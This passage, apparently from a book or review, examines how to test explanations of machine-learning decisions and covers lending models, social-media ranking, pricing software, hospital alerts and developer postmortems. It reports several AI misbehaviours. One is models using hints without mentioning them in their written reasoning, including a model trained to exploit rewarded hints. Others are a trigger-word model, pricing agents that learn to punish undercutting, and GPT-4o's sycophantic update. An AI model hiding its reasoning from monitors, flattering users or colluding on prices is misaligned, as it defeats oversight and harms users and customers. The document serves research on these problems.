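A hand-built model avoids the problem because its builder knows what every input does. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on such models. All of them did well when the model added up weighted inputs, but several did worse when inputs cancelled each other or the output jumped. On a model that required several conditions to hold at once, much like the lender's "both" rule, KernelSHAP had an average squared error of 0.355. Another way of estimating Shapley values had an error of 0.010, so most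 of KernelSHAP's error came from the estimation and not from Shapley's formula. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in a popular software library, where one method had an error of 62.9 on a model for which the correct procedure gives zero.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger word. A perfect method would give that word all the credit, for a score of 1. They tested two versions of the model, one of which obeyed the trigger more reliably:

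| Method | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece of the prompt at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The simplest method performed best, but the test suited it because the response had a single cause, and removing that cause stopped the response. If the prompt had contained the trigger twice, removing either copy might have changed nothing. The low scores in the last column may be partly due to the model, since a word that works only some of the time is less clearly the cause.

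Interactions between inputs also make these methods less accurate when researchers train a network in the usual way. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created artificial data from known rules, in which most of the 20 inputs were irrelevant. When the rule was a weighted sum, LIME's ranking of the inputs had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, and SHAP's had 0.64. When the rule multiplied pairs of inputs, the correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.47, and LIME gave 63 per cent of its total score to irrelevant inputs. Katakam was promoting his own method, which reached 0.53. He also based the true ranking on the rule behind the data, which the networks may not have learned exactly. They fitted their training data perfectly, including its errors, so they may have been using some of the irrelevant inputs.

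Omissions may be harder to explain than additions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit, and tests whether SHAP can identify which patterns inside a language model the edit affected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. If this also holds for lending, it would matter to people denied a loan because they lack something, such as a credit history.

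### Advice on how to get a different decision

Counterfactual advice is easier to test than a score because the lender can make the suggested change in a copy of the woman's application and rerun the model. The usual method looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so the advice is guaranteed to work on the model that refused her.

Someone who follows advice on how to reverse a model's refusal may still be refused if the model has since been retrained. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) set out a test for this in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They train a model, generate advice for everyone it refuses, retrain with the same settings on newer data, and count how much of the advice would still lead to approval. They also argue that advice requiring the smallest change is the most likely to stop working, because it leaves the person only just above the threshold.

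The lender had advised the woman to reach a debt share of 26 per cent, but that advice was out of date by August. If the lender had told her to reach 24 per cent, she would have scored 45.2 and passed. The safer advice would have required her to cut her yearly debt payments by $2,880 instead of $1,920.

How often advice stops being valid depends on what the lender changes. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated advice with eight methods and tested it against eight kinds of change. On a set of breast cancer records, advice from the usual method stayed valid 96 per cent of the time after small random changes to the model's weights, but only 50 per cent of the time after they retrained the model on the same data with a different random seed.

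Half the advice stopped working even though there was no new information. Across the study's four datasets, retraining with a new seed changed only 4.6 per cent of ordinary predictions. Advice is more fragile because it is designed to place people near the threshold, where retrained models disagree most.

Advice expired much less often on the same study's applications for credit secured on a home, so the 50 per cent figure isn't an estimate for loans. One method's advice stayed valid 94.7 per cent of the time on the credit data, averaged over all eight kinds of change, but only 58.5 per cent of the time on the cancer data. Its mathematical guarantee covered only small changes to the weights, and just 11 per cent of its advice on the cancer data stayed valid when the random seed changed.

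RobX, the method that gave the most durable advice in the study, had a durability of at least 99.4 per cent for every dataset and kind of change, but its advice also required people to change the most. A stricter setting on the credit data increased the required changes by 43 per cent without making the advice more durable.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, identify another drawback of durable advice. It has to move people to where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones in the data, which usually means making them resemble the majority. Their theory and 7,020 experimental runs suggest that this widens disparities between groups. They propose that the lender share the burden by choosing, when it retrains, among about equally accurate models, one under which more of its earlier advice still works. This seems fairer to the woman, who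 can't control when the lender retrains, but the lender must keep a record of what it told her.

### Tracing a decision to training records

If the woman asks which past borrowers led the model to refuse her, the direct test is to remove a borrower's record, retrain and see whether her score changes. Doing this for a million records would take a million retrainings. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

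Each record pulls the weights towards values that would have predicted it better. Training stops when the pulls balance. If one record disappears, the weights move until the rest balance again:

change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × slope of the loss on the removed record

Here n is the number of records, and H is the curvature of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss on the other records rises when the model's parameters change.

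Suppose the model is a single number, the predicted percentage of borrowers who default. If 60 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, the prediction is 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1, and the slope for a defaulter is 6 − 100 = −94. The formula predicts that removing one defaulter will lower the prediction by 0.094 percentage points. Retraining without that borrower gives 59/999, or 5.906 per cent, so the estimate is right to three decimal places.

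Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates matched retraining fairly well in shallow networks but often poorly in deeper ones. The formula assumes that training has reached a single minimum, but training a deep network often stops before reaching one, and retraining may lead to a different solution. In 2022, Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates better approximate roughly what would happen if training continued from the existing weights without the record, with a penalty for moving far from them. This helps in studying the existing model, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the borrower had never been in the data.

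Actual retraining is also a poor guide to the effect of one record, because the random seed affects the result too. Suppose a new seed typically moves the woman's score by one point, and one borrower's record moves it by 0.01. The lender would have to train 80,000 models with the record and 80,000 without it to measure the record's effect with a standard error half the size of that effect. In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that such noise often hides the effect of individual records. They concluded that attribution to training data is reliable only for predictions that particular records influence consistently across seeds.

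Researchers can reduce the noise by removing many records at once, or eliminate it by fixing the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did both in *MAGIC*. Their method works backwards through every step of one recorded training run to calculate how each record affected the final output. They then removed random groups of records, retrained with the same seed and compared the results with their predictions. The predictions matched almost perfectly, including for a fine-tuned language model with about two billion parameters, and earlier methods did far worse. But the method needs a fully repeatable training run and a separate calculation for each output. It also explains only how the records affected that run, so another seed might give different answers. This last limit doesn't matter for the woman, because she wants to know about the model that refused her.

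Nobody can check such estimates by retraining the largest models many times. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) estimated how much training passages influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output in larger models, but often shared only words with it in smaller ones. This pattern is evidence about how models generalise, but it doesn't establish that removing those passages would have changed the output.

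A substitute that needs less computation is to search for training text that resembles the output. Madsen and colleagues built such a search into Steerling-8B, a language model from their company, Guide Labs, and state that it measures similarity, not causation. Training text can cause a behaviour without resembling it at all. In subliminal learning, for example, a search for text resembling the model's behaviour would be unlikely to find the number sequences that caused it.

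### The model's own reasons

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a reasoning model's written steps faithfully explain its answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as usual and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or the answer itself hidden in the question's formatting. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, and a faithful explanation would include it.

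Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful accounts were on average longer than the faithful ones, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six artificial settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer marked by a hint. The model learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of its accounts.

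These results show that a model's failure to mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor played no part. They are less informative about the reasons a model does give, since it could leave out the hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately.

A model could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) repeated experiments of this kind, but made the hidden behaviour hard enough that the model had to work through it in writing, and the reasoning then generally revealed it. They argue that to prevent serious harm, a reader must be able to spot misbehaviour in the reasoning, a property they call monitorability, but the account can be incomplete. The woman needs more than monitorability, because a lending model could use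 her age or postcode without writing out any steps.

Monitorability may not last either. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. This could be because the model writes less, which gives a reader less to check, and not because its stated reasons are false more often. Either way, results from 2025 are a doubtful guide to newer models.

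The results of the Behavior Forecaster suggest that reading a model's written reasoning may not be the best way to use it. Some experimental models pass lists of numbers, rather than words, from one reasoning step to the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites recent findings that these lists often don't cause the model's answer.

### Mechanisms inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a network has learned and where in the network it runs. This goes further than scoring inputs, since two networks can give the same answers using different algorithms.

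In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A lender that refused applicants with exactly one of two flags would be using XOR.

A network can compute the XOR of two flags, A and B, by checking that at least one flag, but not both, is present. It can also check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and refuse if either check succeeds. Both methods give the same verdicts through different intermediate steps, so an investigator could in principle inspect the network to see which method it uses.

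Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual ways of finding an explanation. In the first, they searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for logical steps that fitted the activity of the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 different interpretations per circuit.

In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be running. To test a candidate, they changed the activity of the neurons that supposedly represented one of its steps and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both candidates passed perfectly, in 159 places in total. In all, the tiny network had more than 45,000 explanations that met the field's standards, and most of them contradicted one another.

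The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers could not search a large network completely, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

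These are still toy networks, and the count includes circuits that differ by a single connection. Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change the behaviour, but less helpful in a dispute over responsibility, where one account might attribute the decision to flag A and another to a combination of flags.

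*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the task. Methods for explaining AI can fail in a similar way. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity can tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. The activity preserves some information about the words, so the classifier can succeed even though the model has no mechanism for judging sentiment.

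The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network too, and accepting a finding only if the trained network does clearly better. It calls this a low bar because the test cannot resolve the problem in the XOR network, where the explanations fit a network that has learned the task. The paper attributes that problem to overdetermination, in which several parts of a network may each be enough to produce the behaviour, just as either flag was enough to refuse the man. An investigator who disables one part may see no change because another takes over. More targeted interventions can help to separate these parts.

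An explanation is most convincing when it correctly predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to find it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal features that seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step. If they did, replacing them with California features should make the model answer Sacramento instead of Austin, and it did. Swapping in features for other places produced their capitals too. A plausible but wrong explanation probably would not have predicted these results.

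The researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the ones that worked. The test shows that the Texas features affect the answer, but it does not rule out contributions from other routes.

Another approach is to train the model so that part of the explanation is correct by design. Madsen and colleagues require an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. In Steerling-8B, the final score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, so anyone can calculate how removing a concept at that stage would change the score. Its developer reports that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

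Although the arithmetic is exact, a concept's label may not describe everything the concept encodes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The sum also doesn't explain why a concept was active. A lender could truthfully report that "financial risk" accounted for most of a refusal, but the woman still wouldn't know why the model associated her with it.

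### Questions the methods answered reliably

Each method did best on a narrower question than the one people usually ask of it:

| Method | Reliable in these tests | Unreliable in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Finding inputs that matter more than randomly chosen ones | Ranking the inputs to one decision, especially when they interact |
| Removing one input and rerunning | Whether that input alone made the difference | Causes that can each produce the outcome without the other |
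| Counterfactual advice | What would have changed this model's decision | What will satisfy a retrained model, if the advice asks for the smallest change |
| Influence estimates | How groups of records affected one repeatable training run | What a single record would do across different seeds |
| Stated reasons | Revealing behaviour that the model has to work out in writing | Ruling out a factor that the model doesn't mention |
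| Internal mechanisms | Predicting the effect of an intervention that researchers can carry out | Showing that no other mechanism fits |

The most dependable answer for the woman is that she would have got the loan in May with a debt share of 26 per cent. The lender can check this in a second if it still has the May model. A ranking of the reasons for the decision, or an explanation written by the model, would need a separate test before she could rely on it.

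## Field studies of systems that learn or are updated in use

Researchers who study learning systems outside the laboratory compare people, markets or hospitals that had the system with others that didn't. They can't rerun a year of political news or petrol prices with a different algorithm, as a lender can easily do with one loan application. Twitter was unusually well placed to make such a comparison because it had chosen at random which users would get its ranking algorithm.

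### Twitter's control group

Until 2016, Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. It then introduced a model that ranked posts by their predicted relevance to each user and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. The company kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. In a paper that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2022, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared that group with a sample of 4 per cent of the other accounts. For any set of posts, they calculated

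amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw them / share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

An amplification of 0 per cent means ranking made no difference, and 100 per cent means it doubled the audience. For posts by legislators between April and August 2020, amplification was 43 per cent for Canada's Liberals and 167 per cent for its Conservatives. In Britain it was 112 per cent for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives. Ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied, all except Germany.

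Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. In a simple example, two left-wing and two right-wing politicians each reach 10 of every 100 users on the chronological feed and 20 on the ranked feed, so ranking amplifies each by 100 per cent. On the chronological feed, no user sees more than one of them, so each party reaches a combined 20 users. If the ranked feed shows both left-wing politicians to the same 20 users, their party's amplification is zero. If it shows the two right-wing politicians to different users, their party reaches 40 and its amplification is 100 per cent.

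The random assignment makes it very likely that ranking caused the extra reach, but doesn't show why the parties differed. When it announced the results, Twitter called this "a significantly more difficult question to answer" because the pattern comes from interactions between people and the platform, and it asked for further analysis of the root cause. Twitter owned the model and the data, so secrecy can't have been the obstacle.

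Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. If one party's supporters reply to posts more often, a model that learns from replies could amplify that party without using any information about politics. A model that favoured the party's posts directly could produce the same figures. The experiment compared one entire feed with another, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

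The comparison also had no group unaffected by ranking. Users on the chronological feed still saw posts that other people had found through the ranked feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes a slower version of the problem, in which people learn from ranking what kind of post spreads and change what they write. If politicians write angrier posts because anger gets them a larger audience, users on both feeds see angrier posts, and comparing the two feeds would not measure the change.

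### Turning the ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether ranking changes what people think. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 paid American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off. The table shows both effects in percentage points.

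| Change in the share of users who | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, but none in the second are, even though about three times as many participants started on the ranked feed. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

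Gauthier and colleagues found part of the cause. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had a higher share of conservative posts (17.1 per cent, up from 14.6) and a lower share of posts from news organisations (11.3 per cent, down from 26.7). People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. They would keep seeing those activists' posts after switching back, which could explain why turning ranking off had no effect.

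This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised the feed, not the accounts people followed, so something else about the ranked feed could have changed both people's opinions and their choice of accounts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

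In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Ranking may never have affected those attitudes, or its effects may have persisted after the switch. Removing a suspected cause doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show what people would think if they had never been exposed to it.

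### Changing one ingredient of the feed

Researchers can narrow down which part of a ranking system causes an effect by changing less of the system. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts down the X feed for some users and up for others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this experiment, by Piccardi and colleagues, changed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Because the extension targeted only one type of post, the result is much better evidence about hostile content than a comparison of two whole feeds would be.

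Stray and colleagues then tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their 9,386 participants used an extension for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. Only the second significantly reduced hostility by itself. That doesn't establish that the two rankings had different effects, so a direct comparison would be needed to tell whether demoting insults and outrage made a difference.

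Other work suggests why ranking by engagement (clicks, replies and similar responses) promotes hostile posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that such a ranking selected posts expressing 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in a chronological feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*. According to Stanford University's summary of the study (2026), people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, so a model that maximises engagement learns to show them more of these posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that X served more of this material to Democrats, and that the exact reason is unclear. Five years after Twitter's study, researchers understood the general effects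 of ranking better but still couldn't explain a difference between parties.

A system may have changed by the time anyone explains it. X released new ranking code in January 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the algorithm predicts engagement using an architecture taken from the Grok-1 language model instead of hand-designed features. Anyone can read that code, but most of the ranking rules are in the learned weights. An algorithm's effects may also vary while the algorithm stays the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that the switch increased engagement in about a third of the months, so a seven-week experiment may have covered an unusual period.

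### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the difference between what a station charges and what the fuel costs it. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did from price records. They looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station changing prices more often or responding to rivals faster. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became widely available.

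Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it expects competition to change. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict each station's adoption, and measured the effect of predicted adoption on margins. This method assumes that the headquarters' decision affects a station's margin only through the software, which would be false if, say, the brand bought the software as part of a wider plan to raise prices.

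In the 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors, adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. The results for markets with exactly two stations are more revealing:

| Stations using the software | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +28% |

The software affected margins only when both stations used it, just as the lender's "both" rule required both warning flags. An owner who tested the software while the rival still set prices by hand would have seen no effect on margins and might have concluded that it was harmless to customers. A regulator who examined either program alone could have made the same mistake.

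Margins in these markets began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other. Fast software could also discourage price cuts without any learning, since a station gains little from a cut that its rival matches within minutes. But that effect should have appeared much sooner. Managers may instead have spent the year adjusting the settings. The researchers couldn't check because they never saw the software. They knew of no direct evidence that any brand or software company had acted illegally.

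### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In a simulation, researchers can inspect the software and intervene whenever they like. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simulated sellers use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. In each period, a seller chooses one of 15 prices. It has a table with an estimated long-run value for every price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each table has 3,375 entries. After each choice, the seller updates one of them:

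new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × highest value available next period)

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profit. At first the sellers often try prices at random, but they increasingly choose the price with the highest value in the table. The program contains no instruction to cooperate, and the sellers can communicate only through their prices.

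The sellers' profits typically ended up between 70 and 90 on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 is the monopoly level. To find out how, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The sellers had learned to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable.

This experiment identifies a mechanism that the German data could only suggest, but the mechanism in Germany may be different. In the main version, the sellers took about 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which would be 97 years for a station that changed its price every hour. Abada and Lambin argued in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) that high prices in such simulations can also arise because sellers explore too little to discover that a lower price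 would be more profitable. Forcing a seller to cut its price helps to distinguish this from punishment, but only someone who controls the sellers can do that.

Newer systems may take less time to raise prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices and keep written notes from one period to the next. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

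### Testing a seller from its records

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a way for regulators to test a pricing algorithm without reading its code. The test uses regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

For example, a station buys petrol at €1.50 a litre and sells 1,000 litres a day at €1.80, for a profit of €300. If it would have sold 2,000 litres at €1.70, its profit would have been €400, so its regret is €100 a day. A station that competes for customers should eventually notice and cut its price. If it forgoes the €100 month after month, it may be keeping its price high because it expects its rival to do the same. Hartline and colleagues calculate regret separately for each price the seller charged, and a seller passes their test if its regret becomes small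 over time. Comparing the seller's whole record with one fixed alternative price is an easier but weaker test. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) later showed that a rival can manipulate a seller that passes the weaker test into charging high prices.

To run the test, the regulator needs the seller's prices, sales and costs, and some way of knowing how much it would have sold at €1.70. The original proposal requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally, at random, and to record the probability of each choice. The later paper relaxes this requirement by assuming the highest regret consistent with the records. It also shows that a seller can pass by exaggerating its costs. If the station claims to pay €1.65 a litre, its profit appears to be €150 at €1.80 and only €100 at €1.70, so its apparent regret disappears.

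Even an accurate test would show only that a seller's prices look uncompetitive. It wouldn't show whether the algorithm learned to punish rivals or explored too little, though a regulator that only wants lower prices may not need to know which.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Hospitals use models to warn doctors that a patient is likely to deteriorate. If the doctors respond well, many of these predictions won't come true, and the model will look less accurate because its warnings helped.

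Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 50 per cent risk of deteriorating. Without a warning, 50 would deteriorate. Doctors treat all 100 early, which prevents 40 of those cases, so 10 patients deteriorate. The hospital's records then show 90 apparent false alarms. Fifty of these patients would have been fine anyway, and the treatment kept the other 40 from deteriorating. A woman among the 90 can't find out which group she belongs to, because nobody can observe what would have happened to her without early treatment.

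If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the model learns that patients like these have a 10 per cent risk. If it issues warnings only above 20 per cent, it stops warning about them, the doctors stop treating them early, and 50 of the next 100 deteriorate. Another retraining restores the warnings, and the cycle can begin again. The same kind of feedback kept one of the models of Perdomo and colleagues alternating between two predictions forever. In hospitals, rules on updating medical software may slow the cycle.

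Vaid and colleagues (2023) used records of about 130,000 admissions to intensive care to simulate what happens when predictive models are used and retrained. After a single retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted deaths (the share of survivors it correctly gave no warning about) fell by 9 to 39 per cent, depending on the scenario. They also found that introducing a model that predicts kidney injury could make the death model less accurate, because doctors who act on the kidney warnings change which patients die.

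Telling the model which patients received treatment is of limited help, because doctors give more treatment to sicker people. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on data from pneumonia patients, that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed that care to survive.

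A hospital could separate the model's accuracy from the effect of its warnings by hiding a random half of them. In the example, about 25 of the 50 patients whose warnings were hidden would deteriorate, matching the 50 per cent forecast, compared with 5 of the 50 whose doctors saw a warning. But hiding warnings that doctors trust is hard to justify, so this works best before a hospital has adopted the model.

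Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a trial of this kind in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. A model analysed each patient's heart trace, and doctors in one group received an alert if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of these doctors' patients had died, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. High-risk patients whose doctors received alerts also got more intensive care. This is good evidence that the alerts saved lives, though the range of uncertainty nearly included no effect. The researchers wrote that they had yet to establish exactly how the alerts did so.

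### From an effect to the part that caused it

*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sailors who avoided scurvy by eating citrus fruit. A trial could show that the fruit worked without showing that vitamin C was the reason. Showing that would require testing vitamin C alone, without the rest of the fruit.

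The Taiwanese alert combined a risk estimate with an interruption that made a doctor look at the patient again. A second trial could send some doctors reminders without risk estimates about randomly chosen patients. If those patients did just as well, the model's predictions would have added little. Parts of a system can also interact, as the software did at the petrol stations, so researchers need a separate group for each combination they want to test. Field trials can test only a few combinations, because each group needs enough people to detect a difference as small as 0.7 percentage points.

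Without random assignment, researchers also cannot be sure that the system caused the effect. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a system that warned American hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Prompt treatment may well explain the difference, but clinicians may also respond faster on better-staffed wards, where patients would do better anyway. Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences.

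*Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, which uses posts by members of Congress from 2007 to 2019, acknowledges that it can't separate how people respond to a post from how many people the algorithm showed it to. A post with a thousand shares could have been shown to 10,000 people who liked it a great deal or to a million who hardly cared. View counts would help distinguish these cases, but Twitter made them available only after the researchers had collected their data.

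## Reports on failures that developers and investigators tried to trace

A company that builds a learning system can see much more of it than outside researchers can, because it has the code, the training data and the logs, and knows what it changed and when. Developers have published accounts of how they looked for the causes of some prominent failures. Outside investigators have sometimes had similar access, most fully after a fatal car crash in 2018.

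### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it combined several adjustments, including some meant to make better use of users' feedback, stored memories and recent data. OpenAI tests such adjustments separately, then together. The new version generally did well in automated tests, and results from a trial with a small number of users were mostly positive. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but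 OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI's explanation concerns the reward signals, which score the model's responses during training. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could favour flattery because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. Each of the update's changes "had looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

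This resembles the lender's case, where the lender refused the woman only when both new weights were in place, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish that its changes interacted. None of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, so each change could have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing, and together these increases could have been large enough to annoy users. If so, testing each change separately for sycophancy would have been enough to forecast the problem.

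OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by training versions of the model without some of the changes and measuring how sycophantic each one was. Testing every combination of the three changes it names would take eight versions. OpenAI reported no such experiment and called its explanation an "early assessment". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April 2025, it had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it listed feedback as one of several changes that "may have played a part".

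Restoring the old version gave users more balanced responses, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible but doesn't show which part. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems of this kind block a release. That should help it catch another sycophantic model, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

### Three faults around an unchanged model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to faults in the software that runs the models, not to any change in what the models had learned:

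- From 5 August, the system sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip occasionally made absurd tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- From 26 August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The most likely token could then disappear from consideration.

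The three faults affected different models on different hardware at different rates. The first initially affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how work was shared among servers made this fault much more common, and it affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so someone who reached the wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message. One user could therefore get a series of bad answers while another, using the same model, noticed nothing wrong.

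Anthropic saw complaints rise on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with the server change. The complaints had more than one cause, so a search for a single cause would have failed.

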